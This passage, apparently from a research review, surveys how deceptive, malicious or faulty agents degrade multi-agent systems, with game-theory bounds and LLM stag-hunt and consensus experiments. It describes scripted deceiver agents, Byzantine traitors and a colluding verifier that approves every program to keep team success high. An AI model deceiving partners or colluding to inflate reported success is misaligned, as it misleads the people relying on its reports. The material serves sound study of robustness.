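The second liar does more damage than the first because it adds a column to a cluster that is already large. The fifth does almost no further damage because the first four have already connected all the unprotected columns. These totals describe one equilibrium, which may not be the worst, but Moscibroda and colleagues find a similar pattern in general. If the selfish players are unaware of the liars, the price of malice grows roughly as 1 + b²/L + b³/(sL), where s is the number of selfish players, and levels off once there are about L/2 liars.

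A group can have a low price of anarchy and a high price of malice, or the reverse, and the two call for different remedies. Taxes or payments can lead selfish players to cooperate. Malicious players don't respond to incentives, so Moscibroda and colleagues conclude that often the only solution is to keep them out or at least limit their number.

The price of malice measures damage from the worst equilibrium that selfish players might reach, so it doesn't count the loss of cooperation that had kept a group above that level. In the four-player stag hunt, the worst equilibrium is the one where everyone hunts hares for 3 points each. If one player is known to be hunting a hare, the others do the same and get 3 points, so the price of malice is 1, which means no damage. Yet a group that had been catching stags would fall from 10 points each to 3.

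If the other three players instead believe a false claim of "stag", they earn nothing, and the price is 3 divided by 0, or infinite. The rules and the malicious player's move are the same in both cases, so the difference comes only from what the other players know.

The price also assumes that the group settles down. Moscibroda and colleagues show that malicious players can prevent this by repeatedly announcing that they have switched their protection on or off. On a simple chain of computers, one malicious player can keep the others switching their own protection on and off forever. One isn't enough when every computer is connected to every other, but two are enough on any network. LLM agents also may not choose the best available move, even when the situation is stable. Experimenters therefore mostly report how far the observed score dropped.

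### When malicious players improve the result

The price of malice can in principle be less than 1, which means that a selfish group does better with malicious players than without them. Moscibroda and colleagues call the inverse of the price the fear factor. In the virus game, owners who know that some of their neighbours are lying, but not which ones, may install protection they would otherwise have skipped. Each installation also shields other computers, so the owners' caution can reduce the losses caused by their selfishness.

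The analysis assumes that owners know the number of liars and prepare for the worst possible arrangement of them. Under these conditions, Moscibroda and colleagues prove that the fear factor cannot exceed 48/√π, or about 27, but they don't give an example of a network where the benefit comes close to this limit.

*Malicious Bayesian Congestion Games* (Gairing, 2008) gives an example of an actual gain. Three players each choose a route through a network of six links, and the delay on a link equals the number of players using it. Each player has a short route of two links and a long route of three. If everyone takes the short route, no link is shared and each player's delay is 2. If everyone takes the long route, some links carry two players and each player's delay is 5. A player who switched alone to the short route would still have a delay of 5, because the others' long routes already use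 its links. No player has a reason to switch, so this worse outcome is an equilibrium.

Now suppose each player is malicious with a small probability p. A malicious player sends traffic over all six links to slow everyone down. This makes each link slightly slower, and the long route has one more link than the short one. If the others stay on their long routes, a selfish player now expects a delay of 5 + 4p on the long route and 5 + p on the short one. It therefore switches, the others do the same, and the only remaining equilibrium has a delay of 2 + 4p. At p = 0.05, the delay is 2.2 instead of 5. As p approaches zero, the improvement approaches a factor of 2.5, which Gairing shows is the largest improvement malicious players can cause in games of this type.

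The bad equilibrium survived only because the two routes tied. Across this type of game, malice is harmful in the worst case. If every player is equally likely to be malicious and the expected number of malicious players is five, Gairing's bounds put the worst possible equilibrium at between 7 and 9 times the optimum, compared with 2.5 times without malice. The price of malice grows roughly in proportion to the expected number of malicious players.

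### Immunity to faulty members

A designer may care less about how much the other members lose than about whether they lose anything. Abraham, Dolev and colleagues (2006), in *Distributed Computing Meets Game Theory*, call a group's joint plan t-immune if, when up to t members depart from it, every other member still does at least as well as if all had followed it, no matter which members depart or what they do instead.

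Immunity differs from the usual concern in game theory, which is whether anyone gains by departing from the plan. Abraham and colleagues call a plan k-resilient if no coalition of up to k members can depart from it in a way that benefits any of them. They want plans to be immune as well as resilient because some members don't respond to incentives as expected. On the file-sharing network Gnutella, for example, sharing brought users no obvious benefit and some legal risk. Almost 70 per cent shared nothing, yet the top 1 per cent of sharing hosts provided nearly half of all responses. Other members may have faulty computers or be irrational. A plan is robust in the combined sense if coalitions have no reason to depart from it, whatever a limited number of other members do.

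A bargaining example from the lecture slides *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* shows how the two properties differ. If everyone in a group stays to bargain, each gets 2. If anyone goes home, those who leave get 1 and those who stay get 0. No coalition gains by leaving, but a single irrational member who leaves reduces the others' payoffs from 2 to 0. The same is true of a stag hunt that needs every hunter. If three of five hunters are enough, a plan in which all five hunt the stag is 2-immune.

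Immunity is a strict test, and it doesn't distinguish between large and small losses. A fishing plan fails whether one agent can leave the others a fraction of a ton short or can empty the lake. A plan that passes isn't necessarily good. In El Mir and colleagues' stag hunt, a plan in which everyone hunts hares is immune to any number of disruptive members, but it gives up 28 of the 40 points the group could earn.

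How large a coalition a group can resist depends partly on what its designers know and which tools they have. Abraham and colleagues study groups that compute a shared result from private information without a trusted go-between. Their procedure resists coalitions of less than a third of the group even if the designer doesn't know how much each member values the result. For coalitions of up to half, the designer must know this. For larger coalitions, the procedure also depends on cryptography, and the guarantee is only approximate.

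### How the structure of a task limits the damage

Two results show how widely losses can vary among agents that share a system. In one, openly hostile agents control part of the traffic on a network and do only modest harm. In the other, the harm has no upper limit even though no agent is hostile and the only change is that one agent can no longer see one other agent.

*The Effect of Malice on Social Optimum in Linear Load Balancing Games* (Chakrabarty, Karande and Sangwan, 2009) describes a case where the loss is modest. Traffic travels between two points over parallel links, and the delay on each link rises linearly with its traffic. A hostile player controls a share α of the traffic, and a planner controls the rest and tries to keep the delay of that remaining traffic low. Chakrabarty and colleagues define the cost of malice as the delay of the planner's traffic divided by the delay the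 same share of traffic would have in the best arrangement without malice. They prove that this ratio is at most 1 + α/2, and never more than 4/3.

Suppose there are two roads. One always takes an hour, and the other takes x hours when a share x of all traffic uses it. A planner who controls all the traffic does best by sending half down each road, for an average of 0.75 hours. If a hostile player controls a fifth of the traffic and sends it all down the second road, the planner does best by splitting the rest equally, with 0.4 of all traffic on each road. The second road then carries 0.6 of all traffic and takes 0.6 hours, so the planner's traffic averages 0.8 hours. That is about 7 per cent worse than before, within the 10 per cent the bound allows.

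The damage stays small because hostile traffic delays only the roads it uses, and the planner can send its own traffic elsewhere. The hostile player can't even do more harm than the same share of traffic in selfish hands. But the bound depends on the layout. If there is one extra route that runs through every link, the hostile player can send all its traffic that way and slow down everyone at once. Chakrabarty and colleagues note that the cost of malice then grows in proportion to the number of links. (Because their baseline is a planned optimum, their figures aren't directly comparable with a price of malice, which starts from a selfish equilibrium.)

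*Are Multiagent Systems Resilient to Communication Failures?* (Brown, Borowski and Marden, 2017) gives the unlimited case. Its agents take turns revising their choices, and each picks the option with the highest payoff given the others' current choices. One agent then can no longer observe another's choice and has to estimate its own payoffs, for example by assuming the best case, the worst case or the average. In a three-player example, the total payoff falls from 3 − δ to 5δ, where δ can be arbitrarily small. At δ = 0.01, the total drops from 2.99 to 0.05, and none of the ways of estimating prevents this.

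In that example, the hidden agent's choice mattered a great deal to the agent that could no longer see it. Brown and colleagues show that the result can be just as bad when the choice hardly matters, even in games where any agent that improves its own payoff also improves the group's result. A small error in the estimate is enough to reverse one agent's preference between two close options. The others then respond to its new choice, and a series of individually sensible moves can take the group far from where it started. A deceptive agent that misreported its own choice could presumably set off the same process, although Brown and colleagues study lost information, not lies.

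This result concerns the worst possible game and doesn't mean that most systems are so fragile. Brown and colleagues also prove a limit on the harm when agents occasionally try an inferior option. Suppose group results run from 0 to 1, the hidden agent can change the other's payoff by at most ε, and there are N possible combinations of choices. The group then keeps at least 1 − 8εN of its original result. With ε = 0.001 and three agents that each have two options, N is 8 and the group keeps at least 93.6 per cent. With ten such agents, N is 1,024 and the formula guarantees nothing.

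Hiding more information can also reduce the harm. If all agents have the same payoffs and none of them can any longer see the agent whose choice hardly matters, the group keeps at least a fraction 1 − ε of its original result, provided that each agent assumes the best case. The agents then share the same slightly wrong view and don't mislead one another.

An agent's intentions are therefore a poor predictor of how much damage it will do. The damage depends heavily on how many other agents its actions affect, whether they can work around it, and how far the effects of one changed choice spread. A percentage drop measured in one task depends on both the agent and the task, so the same agent may cause a much larger or smaller drop in another.

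### Why agreement is a poor measure of success

When a task has no obvious score, agreement among the agents is an ambiguous substitute. Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt observe that high agreement can indicate either effective coordination or collusion, which is coordination against the interest of those the agents serve. They describe two agreement scores that Curvo devised for a game with hidden traitors. One measures consensus among the faithful agents, and the other measures how consistently the traitors vote as a group. Both are useful for studying how each side coordinates.

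They give the example of a verifier that always accepts another agent's output to keep the team's success rate high. Suppose that a coder writes 100 programs and 70 of them work. A colluding verifier approves all 100, so the two agents agree every time, and 70 per cent of the approved programs work. An honest verifier approves the 70 good programs and rejects 20 of the 30 bad ones. The agents then agree only 80 per cent of the time, so the team scores lower on agreement, even though the share of approved programs that work rises to 87.5 per cent.

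Agents can also agree on a wrong answer without colluding, for instance because they are copies of one model and make the same mistake, or because they all believed the same liar. An experimenter needs a check that doesn't depend on the agents' approval, such as running the programs, to tell these cases from real success. The validity rule in Berdoz and colleagues' number game serves the same purpose.

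## Direct damage and the loss of trust

A drop in a group's score can combine two losses. Direct damage is the loss that the disruptive agent's own acts cause when the other members' choices are held fixed. Behavioural loss is the further loss that occurs when honest agents wrongly change or wrongly keep their choices. To separate the two, an experimenter has to decide which choices to hold fixed for the honest agents. One useful option is the set of choices that would earn them the most, given what the disruptive agent does. The honest agents could not have avoided any loss that remains under those choices.

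A falling score is not enough to determine whether a group has suffered direct damage or a loss of trust, as two hypothetical rounds of Liu and colleagues' stag hunt illustrate. The hunt succeeds if at least three of the five players choose stag. Each player gets 4 points for a successful stag hunt, 0 for a failed one and 2 for hunting hare, so the group earns 20 points when all five hunt stag.

- **One defector.** One agent hunts a hare. If the other four kept hunting the stag, the group would earn 18 points. But two of them take fright and hunt hares as well, the hunt fails, and the group earns 6. The direct damage is 2 points and the behavioural loss is 12.
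- **Three defectors.** Three agents hunt hares, and the two honest agents keep hunting the stag. The group again earns 6 points. It could have earned at most 10, with everyone hunting hares, so the direct damage is 10 points and the behavioural loss is 4.

In both rounds, the agents play three hares and two stags, and the score falls from 20 to 6. But the honest agents needed reassurance in the first round and a warning in the second.

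### One false "stag" among four hunters

The experiment by El Mir and colleagues allows this kind of split because the scripted agent always behaves the same way and the hunt needs all four players. They ran 720 trials with six model families, in three line-ups of four models. The figures below come from the first line-up (Mixtral, Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek), with 20 trials of five rounds in each condition.

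All four agents hunted the stag in 77 per cent of rounds without a deceiver, and in none with one. The unanimity rule guarantees this fall to zero whenever one member always hunts a hare, so the fall is not evidence about LLM agents. The honest agents' choices are more informative.

| Honest agents hunting the stag | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No deceiver | 98% | 91% | 86% | 86% | 85% |
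| One deceiver | 98% | 43% | 43% | 27% | 38% |
| Two deceivers | 100% | 23% | 30% | 30% | 33% |
| One agent that breaks its word half the time | 97% | 62% | 50% | 48% | 48% |

Almost every honest agent believed the first false claim of "stag", and more than half had stopped cooperating one round later. A small part of this drop would have happened anyway, since cooperation also fell from 98 to 91 per cent in groups without a deceiver.

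The honest agents' average payoff fell from 8.0 points a round to 1.5. El Mir and colleagues don't break down this loss, but a breakdown can be calculated from their figures. Once a stag is out of reach, an honest agent can earn at most 3 points a round, by hunting a hare, so 5.0 of the 6.5 points lost were unavoidable. The other 1.5 points, a little under a quarter of the loss, were lost because honest agents continued to trust the others and kept hunting the stag.

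The honest agents had no reason to doubt the deceiver in round 1, and they earned almost nothing. In the four later rounds, they had already seen it break its word, but they still earned 0.8 to 1.3 points less than the safe payoff of 3. Of the average shortfall of 1.5 points per round, about 0.6 came from the surprise in round 1 and about 0.9 from trusting the deceiver after its first betrayal.

The split changes if the honest agents' choices are fixed at what they were without a deceiver, when they hunted the stag 89 per cent of the time. Had they kept doing so against the deceiver, they would have earned only 0.3 points a round. By this calculation, the direct damage is 7.7 points, and the agents won back 1.2 of those points by becoming more cautious. This calculation measures how much the agents gained by adapting, while the first measures how much they still lost by adapting too little.

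El Mir and colleagues write that about half of the honest agents kept cooperating after they had detected the betrayal. That figure averages all five rounds, including the first. From round 2 onwards, the share in their table ranges from 27 to 43 per cent.

### When less cooperation pays more

If one member is certain to hunt a hare, every honest agent that hunts the stag gets nothing instead of the 3 points it would get for hunting a hare. The honest agents' average payoff is 3 × (1 − c), where c is the share of them hunting the stag. Less cooperation therefore means a higher payoff, as four of El Mir and colleagues' conditions show. In two of those conditions, the agents formed a star, in which a central agent, the hub, sees everyone's word and the others see only the hub's.

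| Condition | Honest agents hunting the stag | Honest agents' payoff per round |
|---|---|---|
| One deceiver, everyone sees every word | 50% | 1.5 |
| Two deceivers, everyone sees every word | 43% | 1.7 |
| Star, honest hub, one deceiver elsewhere | 28% | 2.2 |
| Star, deceiver as hub | 13% | 2.6 |

El Mir and colleagues conclude that the star network makes the deceiver's damage worse, because honest cooperation drops from 50 per cent to between 13 and 28 per cent. But the honest agents scored higher in the star, and highest when the deceiver was at its centre, because few of them trusted it and so few lost their 3 points. They may also have scored slightly higher with two deceivers than with one, although the margins of error for those two scores overlap.

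Cooperation can also rise while welfare falls in a social dilemma. Madmoun and Lahlou (2025), in *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, ran the stag hunt experiment that El Mir and colleagues built on. In groups of four different models, a one-word message raised cooperation from 0 to 96.7 per cent. They then added messages to a ten-round public goods game in which players could pay to punish one another. When the game multiplied contributions by 1.6, messages raised the contribution rate from 48 to 71 per cent but lowered the average payoff from 184.4 to 127.5 tokens. When the multiplier was 4, messages raised both the contribution rate, from 55 to 100 per cent, and the average payoff, from 457.9 to 480 tokens.

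Madmoun and Lahlou attribute the first result to the exploitation and punishment of agents that signalled cooperation. Exploitation alone can't lower the average, since it only moves tokens between players, and every contributed token adds to the group's total. The fall in the average must therefore come from the punishments, which lower the payoffs of both the punisher and the punished.

### Agents that give up and agents that persist

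The models behind the 43 per cent average in round 2 fall into two groups. El Mir and colleagues count an honest agent as having switched permanently if, after the first betrayal, it hunts hares in every remaining round. They call a model defection-prone if it does this in more than half of its trials, and cooperation-persistent otherwise. In the first line-up, DeepSeek switched permanently in all 19 of its honest trials and Mixtral in all 13. Llama did so in 3 of 13 and Qwen in 2 of 15.

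The agents' written reasoning gives some idea of the difference. In one trial, Mixtral noted in round 2 that Agent 2 had said "stag" but hunted a hare, expected it to do so again, and took the safe 3 points. In another, Qwen had been betrayed for four rounds and earned nothing. In round 5 it acknowledged that one player had consistently hunted hares, but suggested that the repeated cooperative words might be a sign of growing trust, and hunted the stag again.

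Mixtral and Claude Sonnet referred to betrayal in 88 to 92 per cent of their reasoning, compared with 16 to 21 per cent for Qwen and Llama. The persistent models may therefore often have failed to consider the betrayal, rather than considered and forgiven it. These percentages include trials without a deceiver, so they partly reflect each model's general tendency to mention betrayal.

A model's label can change with group size, as GPT-4o's did. El Mir and colleagues class it as defection-prone in four-player groups, where it switched permanently in all 27 honest trials across two line-ups. They class it as cooperation-persistent in groups of five and six, where it switched in 5 of 11 trials and 5 of 16. They mark the model as consistent in both tables but describe its behaviour as mixed in the text.

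A difference in counting may explain part of the discrepancy. The four-player count includes 12 trials in which GPT-4o hunted a hare from the first round, before anyone had betrayed it. But it also switched in all of the other 15 trials. Its response to betrayal seems to depend on the size of the group or on which models it plays with. The labels also depend on a cut-off at one half. In the second line-up, Qwen switched in 7 of 15 trials, so one more switch would have changed its type.

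### Suspicion without a deceiver

Honest agents can break cooperation even when no deceptive agent is present. El Mir and colleagues ran further trials in which every player was an ordinary LLM agent, and varied whose words each agent could see. In a ring, each agent sees only its two neighbours' words. The prompt described these limits in some trials but not in others. The table gives the share of rounds in which all four agents hunted the stag, with the average payoff in brackets.

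| Who sees what | Agents told | Agents not told |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone sees every word | 70% (7.6) | 100% (10) |
| Ring | 5% (2.4) | 100% (10) |
| Star | 0% (2.3) | 80% (8.4) |

In the ring, agents that didn't know about the limit cooperated perfectly with one word missing, so the missing word alone can't explain why the informed agents failed. No agent was disruptive, so there was no direct damage, and the loss came entirely from the informed agents' behaviour.

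Agents in the informed star earned 2.3 points each with no deceiver, and honest agents in the star with a deceiving hub earned 2.6. If El Mir and colleagues told the agents about the star in both cases, as the low cooperation suggests, the deceiver did no measurable harm because suspicion had already eliminated the cooperation that the deceiver could have destroyed. An experimenter who used the informed star as a baseline would conclude that the group was immune to deception.

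The suspicion was mistaken, but an agent could reach it by reasoning. Suppose an agent in the ring puts the chance that each neighbour will hunt the stag at 0.9. The stag is still worth hunting if the agent puts the unseen player's chance at only 0.37, because the chance that all three hunt is then 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.37, or about 0.3, which is just high enough. However, each neighbour also has a player it can't see, and an agent that allows for its neighbours' doubts will trust what they say less.

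El Mir and colleagues similarly conjecture that the informed agents start to reason about the intentions of players they can't see. But the two groups' prompts also differ in other ways. The experimenters told the informed agents to consider what unseen players might have said, then asked them, "Is it safe to cooperate?" For the uninformed agents, they removed the number of players from the prompt and hid unseen players' earlier moves as well as their words.

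In the row where everyone sees every word, cooperation is 70 per cent with one prompt and 100 per cent with the other, which gives an idea of how much the wording matters. Such effects are common enough to take seriously. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, found that swapping the order in which a prompt listed two actions lowered one model's cooperation by 58 points.

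The extra question can't easily explain the whole fall from 70 to 5 per cent in the ring, since El Mir and colleagues asked it of all informed agents. But a question about unseen players has a stronger effect when some players are unseen. Testing a ring whose agents know about the limit but aren't asked the question would show how much the knowledge itself matters.

Agents can also carry suspicion over from earlier games. Madmoun and Lahlou had agents play a series of simpler games, several of which reward defection, before a public goods game with punishment. After each simpler game, another model, Claude Opus 4.1, wrote a strategic lesson for the players. Agents that played the whole series earned 153.6 tokens in the final game, compared with 211.7 for agents with no training. When the experimenters replaced the lessons with empty advice such as "Consider your options carefully", agents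 that played the same series earned 251.1.

Pessimism carried over from the earlier games appeared in 62 per cent of the reasoning after the strategic lessons and in under 5 per cent after the empty ones. One agent, for example, defected from the first round to avoid being the only cooperator. But the paper reports a cooperation rate of 0 per cent in both cases, so the gap in payoffs must come from something this rate doesn't measure, such as partial contributions or punishment.

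### When a program inverts the agents' choices

Liu and colleagues recorded each corrupted agent's choice before their program inverted it, so they could calculate one success rate from the agents' original choices and another from the choices the program carried out. They tested seven models. Each group contained copies of a single model and ran for up to four rounds.

With five players and a threshold of three, the success rate is 97 per cent by both the original and the executed choices when the program inverts one agent's choice. When it inverts four, the success rate is 78 per cent by the original choices and 12 per cent by the executed ones. Someone who saw only the executed choices would conclude that the agents had stopped cooperating, although in most groups enough agents had chosen stag to succeed.

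Much of this gap follows arithmetically from the inversion. If all five agents choose the stag and the program inverts two of their choices, three stags remain and the hunt succeeds. If it inverts three, only two stags remain and the hunt fails, so a group in which everyone wants to cooperate must fail once corruption exceeds 40 per cent. With four agents inverted, the hunt can succeed only if some of those four choose hares, which the program then turns into stags.

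Whether the honest agents were right to keep choosing the stag depends on the payoffs. Liu and colleagues derive a cutoff for this, which works as follows:

1. With these payoffs, the stag pays if S, the probability that at least two of the other four players report a stag, is at least one half.
2. Suppose that each of the others reports a stag with probability q, independently. The stag hunter is left without enough partners if none of them does so, which has probability (1 − q)⁴, or if exactly one does, which has probability 4q(1 − q)³.
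3. So S = 1 − (1 − q)⁴ − 4q(1 − q)³. At q = 0.3 this is 0.35, and at q = 0.4 it is 0.52. It reaches one half at about q = 0.39.

If everyone chooses the stag, an honest agent sees 75 per cent of the other four agents report stag when the program inverts one agent, 50 per cent when it inverts two, 25 per cent when it inverts three, and none when it inverts four. An agent that used this share as its estimate of q would keep hunting the stag with one or two corrupted members and stop with three or four.

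Honest agents were about 50 percentage points more likely to choose the stag when every earlier report was "stag" than when none was. Rules that combine the cutoff with the visible reports matched 83 to 85 per cent of the honest agents' choices. Liu and colleagues stress that this agreement doesn't show that the agents calculate a cutoff.

The agents still trusted too much. Honest agents earned an average of 1.44 points a turn with four members inverted and 1.70 with three, when hunting hares would have guaranteed them 2. They may have kept trusting partly because the prompt asked them to help the group reach the best outcome. With four members inverted, the agents' original choices would have earned 3.03 points under the same payoff rule if the program had carried them out unchanged.

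Liu and colleagues have no runs without corruption for groups of three or five, so the amount of trust that the corruption destroyed is unknown. The 78 per cent comes from agents that had already read false reports, and there is no record of what they would have chosen otherwise. A model may also do badly under corruption because it plays the game badly. In the uncorrupted two-player runs, five of the seven models earned the full 4 points, while Llama 3.1 and GPT-5 mini earned about 3.6.

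The program also changes the report and the move together, so the results don't isolate the harm caused by a false report. To measure that, an experimenter would have to falsify an agent's report but still carry out its original choice. Liu and colleagues tried replacing the inversion with a coin toss, and groups succeeded more often in the first two rounds, but the coin toss also decided both the report and the move.

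### Too much trust and too little

An agent trusts too much if it relies on others when the chance that they will do their part is below the break-even point, and too little if it refuses when the chance is above it. The break-even point depends on the game. In El Mir and colleagues' stag hunt, it is a 30 per cent chance that all the others hunt the stag. If a member always defects, the chance is zero, so any trust after the first betrayal is an error. In the informed ring without a deceiver, agents erred by withdrawing trust.

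The agent that breaks its word half the time is a harder case. If the three honest agents had kept hunting the stag regardless, they would have succeeded in half the rounds and averaged 5 points, and if they had all given up, they would have earned 3. They did neither, and averaged 2.37. With a margin of error of 0.73, they may have done as well as by giving up, but they fell far short of 5.

Each honest agent's caution was reasonable given the others' caution. If the unreliable agent has an even chance of cooperating, hunting the stag is worthwhile only when there is at least a 60 per cent chance that both other honest agents will hunt it too. By round 3, only half of the honest agents were hunting it. They would have done better if they had all continued, but an agent that continued alone would have lost.

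Either error can look like a sensible reaction, so researchers need to know what the right choice would have been. Chu and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, built 324 scenarios in which the right choice can be calculated exactly, because the rules state all costs and probabilities. In each scenario, a model works with partners that sometimes fail, and decides three times whether to rely on them, check them, help them or take over. Seven models were tested. The best, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, made all three decisions correctly in 314 scenarios (96.9 per cent), and the weakest, Qwen3.8 27B, did so in 56.5 per cent.

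Several models reacted to evidence in the right direction but still chose badly. In one pair of cases, the cheapest choice was to keep a basic contract after a partner succeeded and switch to a performance contract after a partner failed. Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 chose the performance contract after the success and an even more protective one after the failure. Similarly, the fall in cooperation from 98 to 43 per cent in the stag hunts shows that the agents reacted, but not that they reacted by the right amount.

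Checking a partner can be wasteful too. In 32 of Chu and Huang's scenarios, it was best not to test either partner, yet Gemini tested in 26 of them and Sonnet in 29. Across all models, 61 of the 108 unnecessary tests could not have changed what the model should do next, so they had no value even before subtracting their cost. One of the other tests cost 0.30 but reduced the expected loss by only 0.046.

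According to *Trust Between AI Agents* (2026), agents can keep checking one another more than necessary long after a burst of failures, and some models respond to one unreliable agent by rechecking all the others. The honest majority then does extra work that the faulty agent didn't directly cause. A warning about bad members can also slow a group whose only task is to agree on a number.

*CONSCIENTIA* (Sinha, Das and colleagues, 2026) measures the two errors separately. In its simulation of New York, 150 travellers try to reach a destination, while 100 other agents try to persuade them to pass advertising billboards. No agent knows which group the others belong to. The paper counts it as gullibility when a traveller immediately follows a misleading suggestion, and as over-refusal when it rejects a fellow traveller's good advice. A traveller that ignored everyone would get the best possible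 score for gullibility and the worst possible score for over-refusal.

Over ten rounds of training, the travellers refused good advice less often and still resisted more than 90 per cent of the misleading suggestions. Yet in every version, at least 70.7 per cent of them passed a billboard at some point. Sinha and colleagues attribute this to delayed or indirect influence, which a measure of immediate compliance misses. The share of travellers that reached their destination rose from 46.0 to 57.3 per cent, but the version with the highest arrival rate wasn't the best at avoiding billboards.

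### Conditional cooperation among people

People also cooperate less when others cooperate less. In *Are people conditionally cooperative?* (2001), Fischbacher, Gaechter and Fehr asked participants in a public goods experiment how much they would contribute for each level of contribution by the others. Half were conditional cooperators, who gave more when others gave more, and about a third gave nothing regardless of what the others gave. This mixture can explain why contributions in repeated games usually start high and then decline. In *Conditional cooperation* (2018), Thöni and Volk combined 17 replications with more than 7,000 individual observations and again found that conditional cooperation was the most common pattern.

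The closest human parallel to the split between direct damage and behavioural loss comes from *One bad apple?* (de Oliveira, Croson and Eckel, 2014). The study first identified which participants were selfish and then assigned participants to groups. Selfish players lowered a group's result by contributing less themselves and by leading conditional cooperators to contribute less. The second effect grew with the number of selfish players. Telling participants which types were in their group did not change these results.

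When one player defects, withdrawing cooperation in response lowers the group's total in a public goods game but raises it in a unanimous stag hunt. Suppose four players each have 20 points, and each point contributed returns 0.4 points to every player. If all contribute everything, the group ends with 128 points. If one contributes nothing and the others still contribute everything, the group ends with 116, so the direct damage is 12. If the other three then stop contributing too, the group ends with 80, so their reaction removes another 36 points. In the four-player stag hunt where one player is certain to defect, the same reaction raises the group's total from 3 points to 12.

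A conditional cooperator that stops giving protects itself from exploitation but can multiply the group's loss. In the unanimous hunt, giving up after a betrayal is everyone's best option. An agent that learned to withdraw in one of these games would be making a mistake if it did the same in the other.

LLM agents don't reliably share the human pattern. Bin Tareaf had groups of four agents play this public goods game for ten rounds and compared them with published human results. First-round contributions were close to the human level for eight of eleven models, but no model matched the human level in the last round. A one-round experiment could therefore make the agents look much more like people than they are, because conditional cooperators can be identified only after they have seen what the others give.

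## Failure to agree on a common value

Agents that plan together often have to settle on one choice, and agreeing may matter more than which choice they make. Agreement is then a coordination problem, and a group can fail at it by never reaching a decision or by reaching a bad one. In distributed computing, liveness means that the group reaches a decision, and validity means that the rules allow the decision.

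In the number game by Berdoz and colleagues, liveness fails if the honest agents are still divided after 50 rounds, for example between 30 and 41. If they vote to stop while divided, or settle on a number none of them started with, validity fails.

There tends to be a trade-off between making sure a group reaches a decision and protecting it from a wrong one. A group that adopts the first proposal it hears always decides, but a liar that speaks first can choose for everyone. A group that needs every member's consent can't adopt a proposal that an honest member rejects, but any member can stall it forever. Failure to decide is obvious, so someone can restart the group or take over, but a wrong decision may be mistaken for success.

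### Why three members can't cope with one liar

Pease, Shostak and Lamport (1980), in *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults*, proved how large a group must be to guarantee agreement. The result assumes that all N members can send one another private, unsigned messages and that the network is synchronous, meaning messages arrive within a known time. If B members are Byzantine, some procedure guarantees exact agreement among the rest if and only if N ≥ 3B + 1. A group therefore needs at least four members to tolerate one Byzantine member, and at least seven to tolerate two. According to the Microsoft Research page on the paper, people had generally assumed until then that three computers could tolerate one faulty one.

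Lamport and colleagues explain the three-member case with a commander and two lieutenants. Loyal lieutenants must both do the same thing, and if the commander is loyal, they must obey the order. Suppose that Lieutenant 1 receives an order to attack, but Lieutenant 2 reports an order to retreat. There are two possible explanations:

- The commander is loyal and ordered both to attack, and Lieutenant 2 is lying.
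- The commander is a traitor who sent the two lieutenants different orders, and Lieutenant 2 is telling the truth.

Lieutenant 1 can't tell whether the commander or Lieutenant 2 is the traitor, so he has to attack in case the commander is loyal. By the same reasoning, Lieutenant 2 has to obey an order to retreat, whatever Lieutenant 1 reports. A traitorous commander can therefore make one loyal lieutenant attack and the other retreat. Pease and colleagues prove that no number of further messages solves this.

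The same problem affects larger groups. If six generals could cope with two traitors, three generals could cope with one, because each of the three could simulate two of the six. Three generals can't cope with one traitor, so six can't cope with two.

With a fourth general, the loyal generals can agree despite one traitor. Each lieutenant tells the other two what order he received, then follows the majority of the three orders he has heard. If the commander is loyal, a traitorous lieutenant can falsify only one of the three orders each loyal lieutenant hears, so the majority still matches the commander's order. If the commander is the traitor and sends "attack" to two lieutenants and "retreat" to the third, all three lieutenants relay their orders truthfully, so each counts two attacks and one retreat.

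The procedure requires much more communication in larger groups. With ten generals and three possible traitors, sending a single order reliably takes four rounds and 3,609 messages.

The theorem guarantees that a suitable procedure exists, but LLM agents that are simply asked to agree may not find it or follow it.

The impossibility proof also depends on the liar being able to tell different members different things. If everyone receives the same messages, the requirement falls to N ≥ 2B + 1, a result that *Exact Byzantine Consensus on Undirected Graphs under Local Broadcast Model* (2019) traces to Rabin and Ben-Or. Agents in both of the following studies broadcast their proposals this way, so their task is easier than the generals'.

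### When honest agents fail to agree

Pease and colleagues note that when nobody is faulty, members can usually agree just by exchanging their values and computing some kind of average. In the number game, an average could break the validity rule, but the agents could reach a valid consensus after one exchange if they all announced their starting numbers and then adopted the lowest.

Berdoz and colleagues didn't give their agents such a rule. They prompted each agent to look at what most agents were proposing and to propose a number that would help the group agree. This helps little at the start because four numbers drawn at random from 0 to 50 are all different about 89 per cent of the time. The agents have to find a way to break the tie and then stick to it.

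Berdoz and colleagues tested whether groups of 4, 8 and 16 agents could agree on a common value. The agents ran on Qwen3-8B or Qwen3-14B, two small open-weight models. Without any Byzantine agents, only 41.6 per cent of runs ended in valid consensus.

| Runs without Byzantine agents | Valid consensus |
|---|---|
| All runs | 41.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 15.8% |
| Qwen3-14B | 67.4% |
| Groups of 4 | 46.6% |
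| Groups of 16 | 33.3% |
| Qwen3-14B, prompt mentions possible Byzantine agents | 59.1% |
| Qwen3-14B, prompt for a purely honest group | 75.4% |

(The paper reports 600 runs across 12 combinations of model, group size and prompt, which would be 50 runs each, but elsewhere gives 25 runs per combination.)

In most failures, the group ran out of time before agreeing (a loss of liveness). Switching from the larger model to the smaller one lowered the success rate by 51.6 percentage points, while increasing the group from 4 agents to 16 lowered it by 13.3. Because the choice of model mattered so much, these rates are weak evidence of how often groups of much stronger models would fail.

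The prompt that mentioned possible Byzantine agents lowered Qwen3-14B's success by 16.3 points, and agreement took about twice as long, even though every agent was honest. As in the stag hunts without a deceiver, suspicion alone may have done damage. But the size of the effect is uncertain because the other prompt, as printed in the appendix, assures the agents that none of them are Byzantine, although the main text describes it as leaving out any reference to Byzantine agents. The 16.3 points therefore measure the difference between a warning and a reassurance, and a prompt that didn't mention Byzantine agents might have given a result somewhere in between.

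### Why stalling is easier than steering

Berdoz and colleagues then added one to four Byzantine agents to eight honest ones running on Qwen3-14B. They report that even one made the success rate collapse. The honest agents rarely settled on an invalid number, and most of the additional failures were again timeouts.

The voting rule helps explain this pattern. The game stops only if two thirds of all agents, including the Byzantine ones, vote to stop. If the Byzantine agents never do, all the required votes must come from honest agents.

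| Byzantine agents | All agents | Votes needed to stop | Honest agents that can hold out without blocking the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
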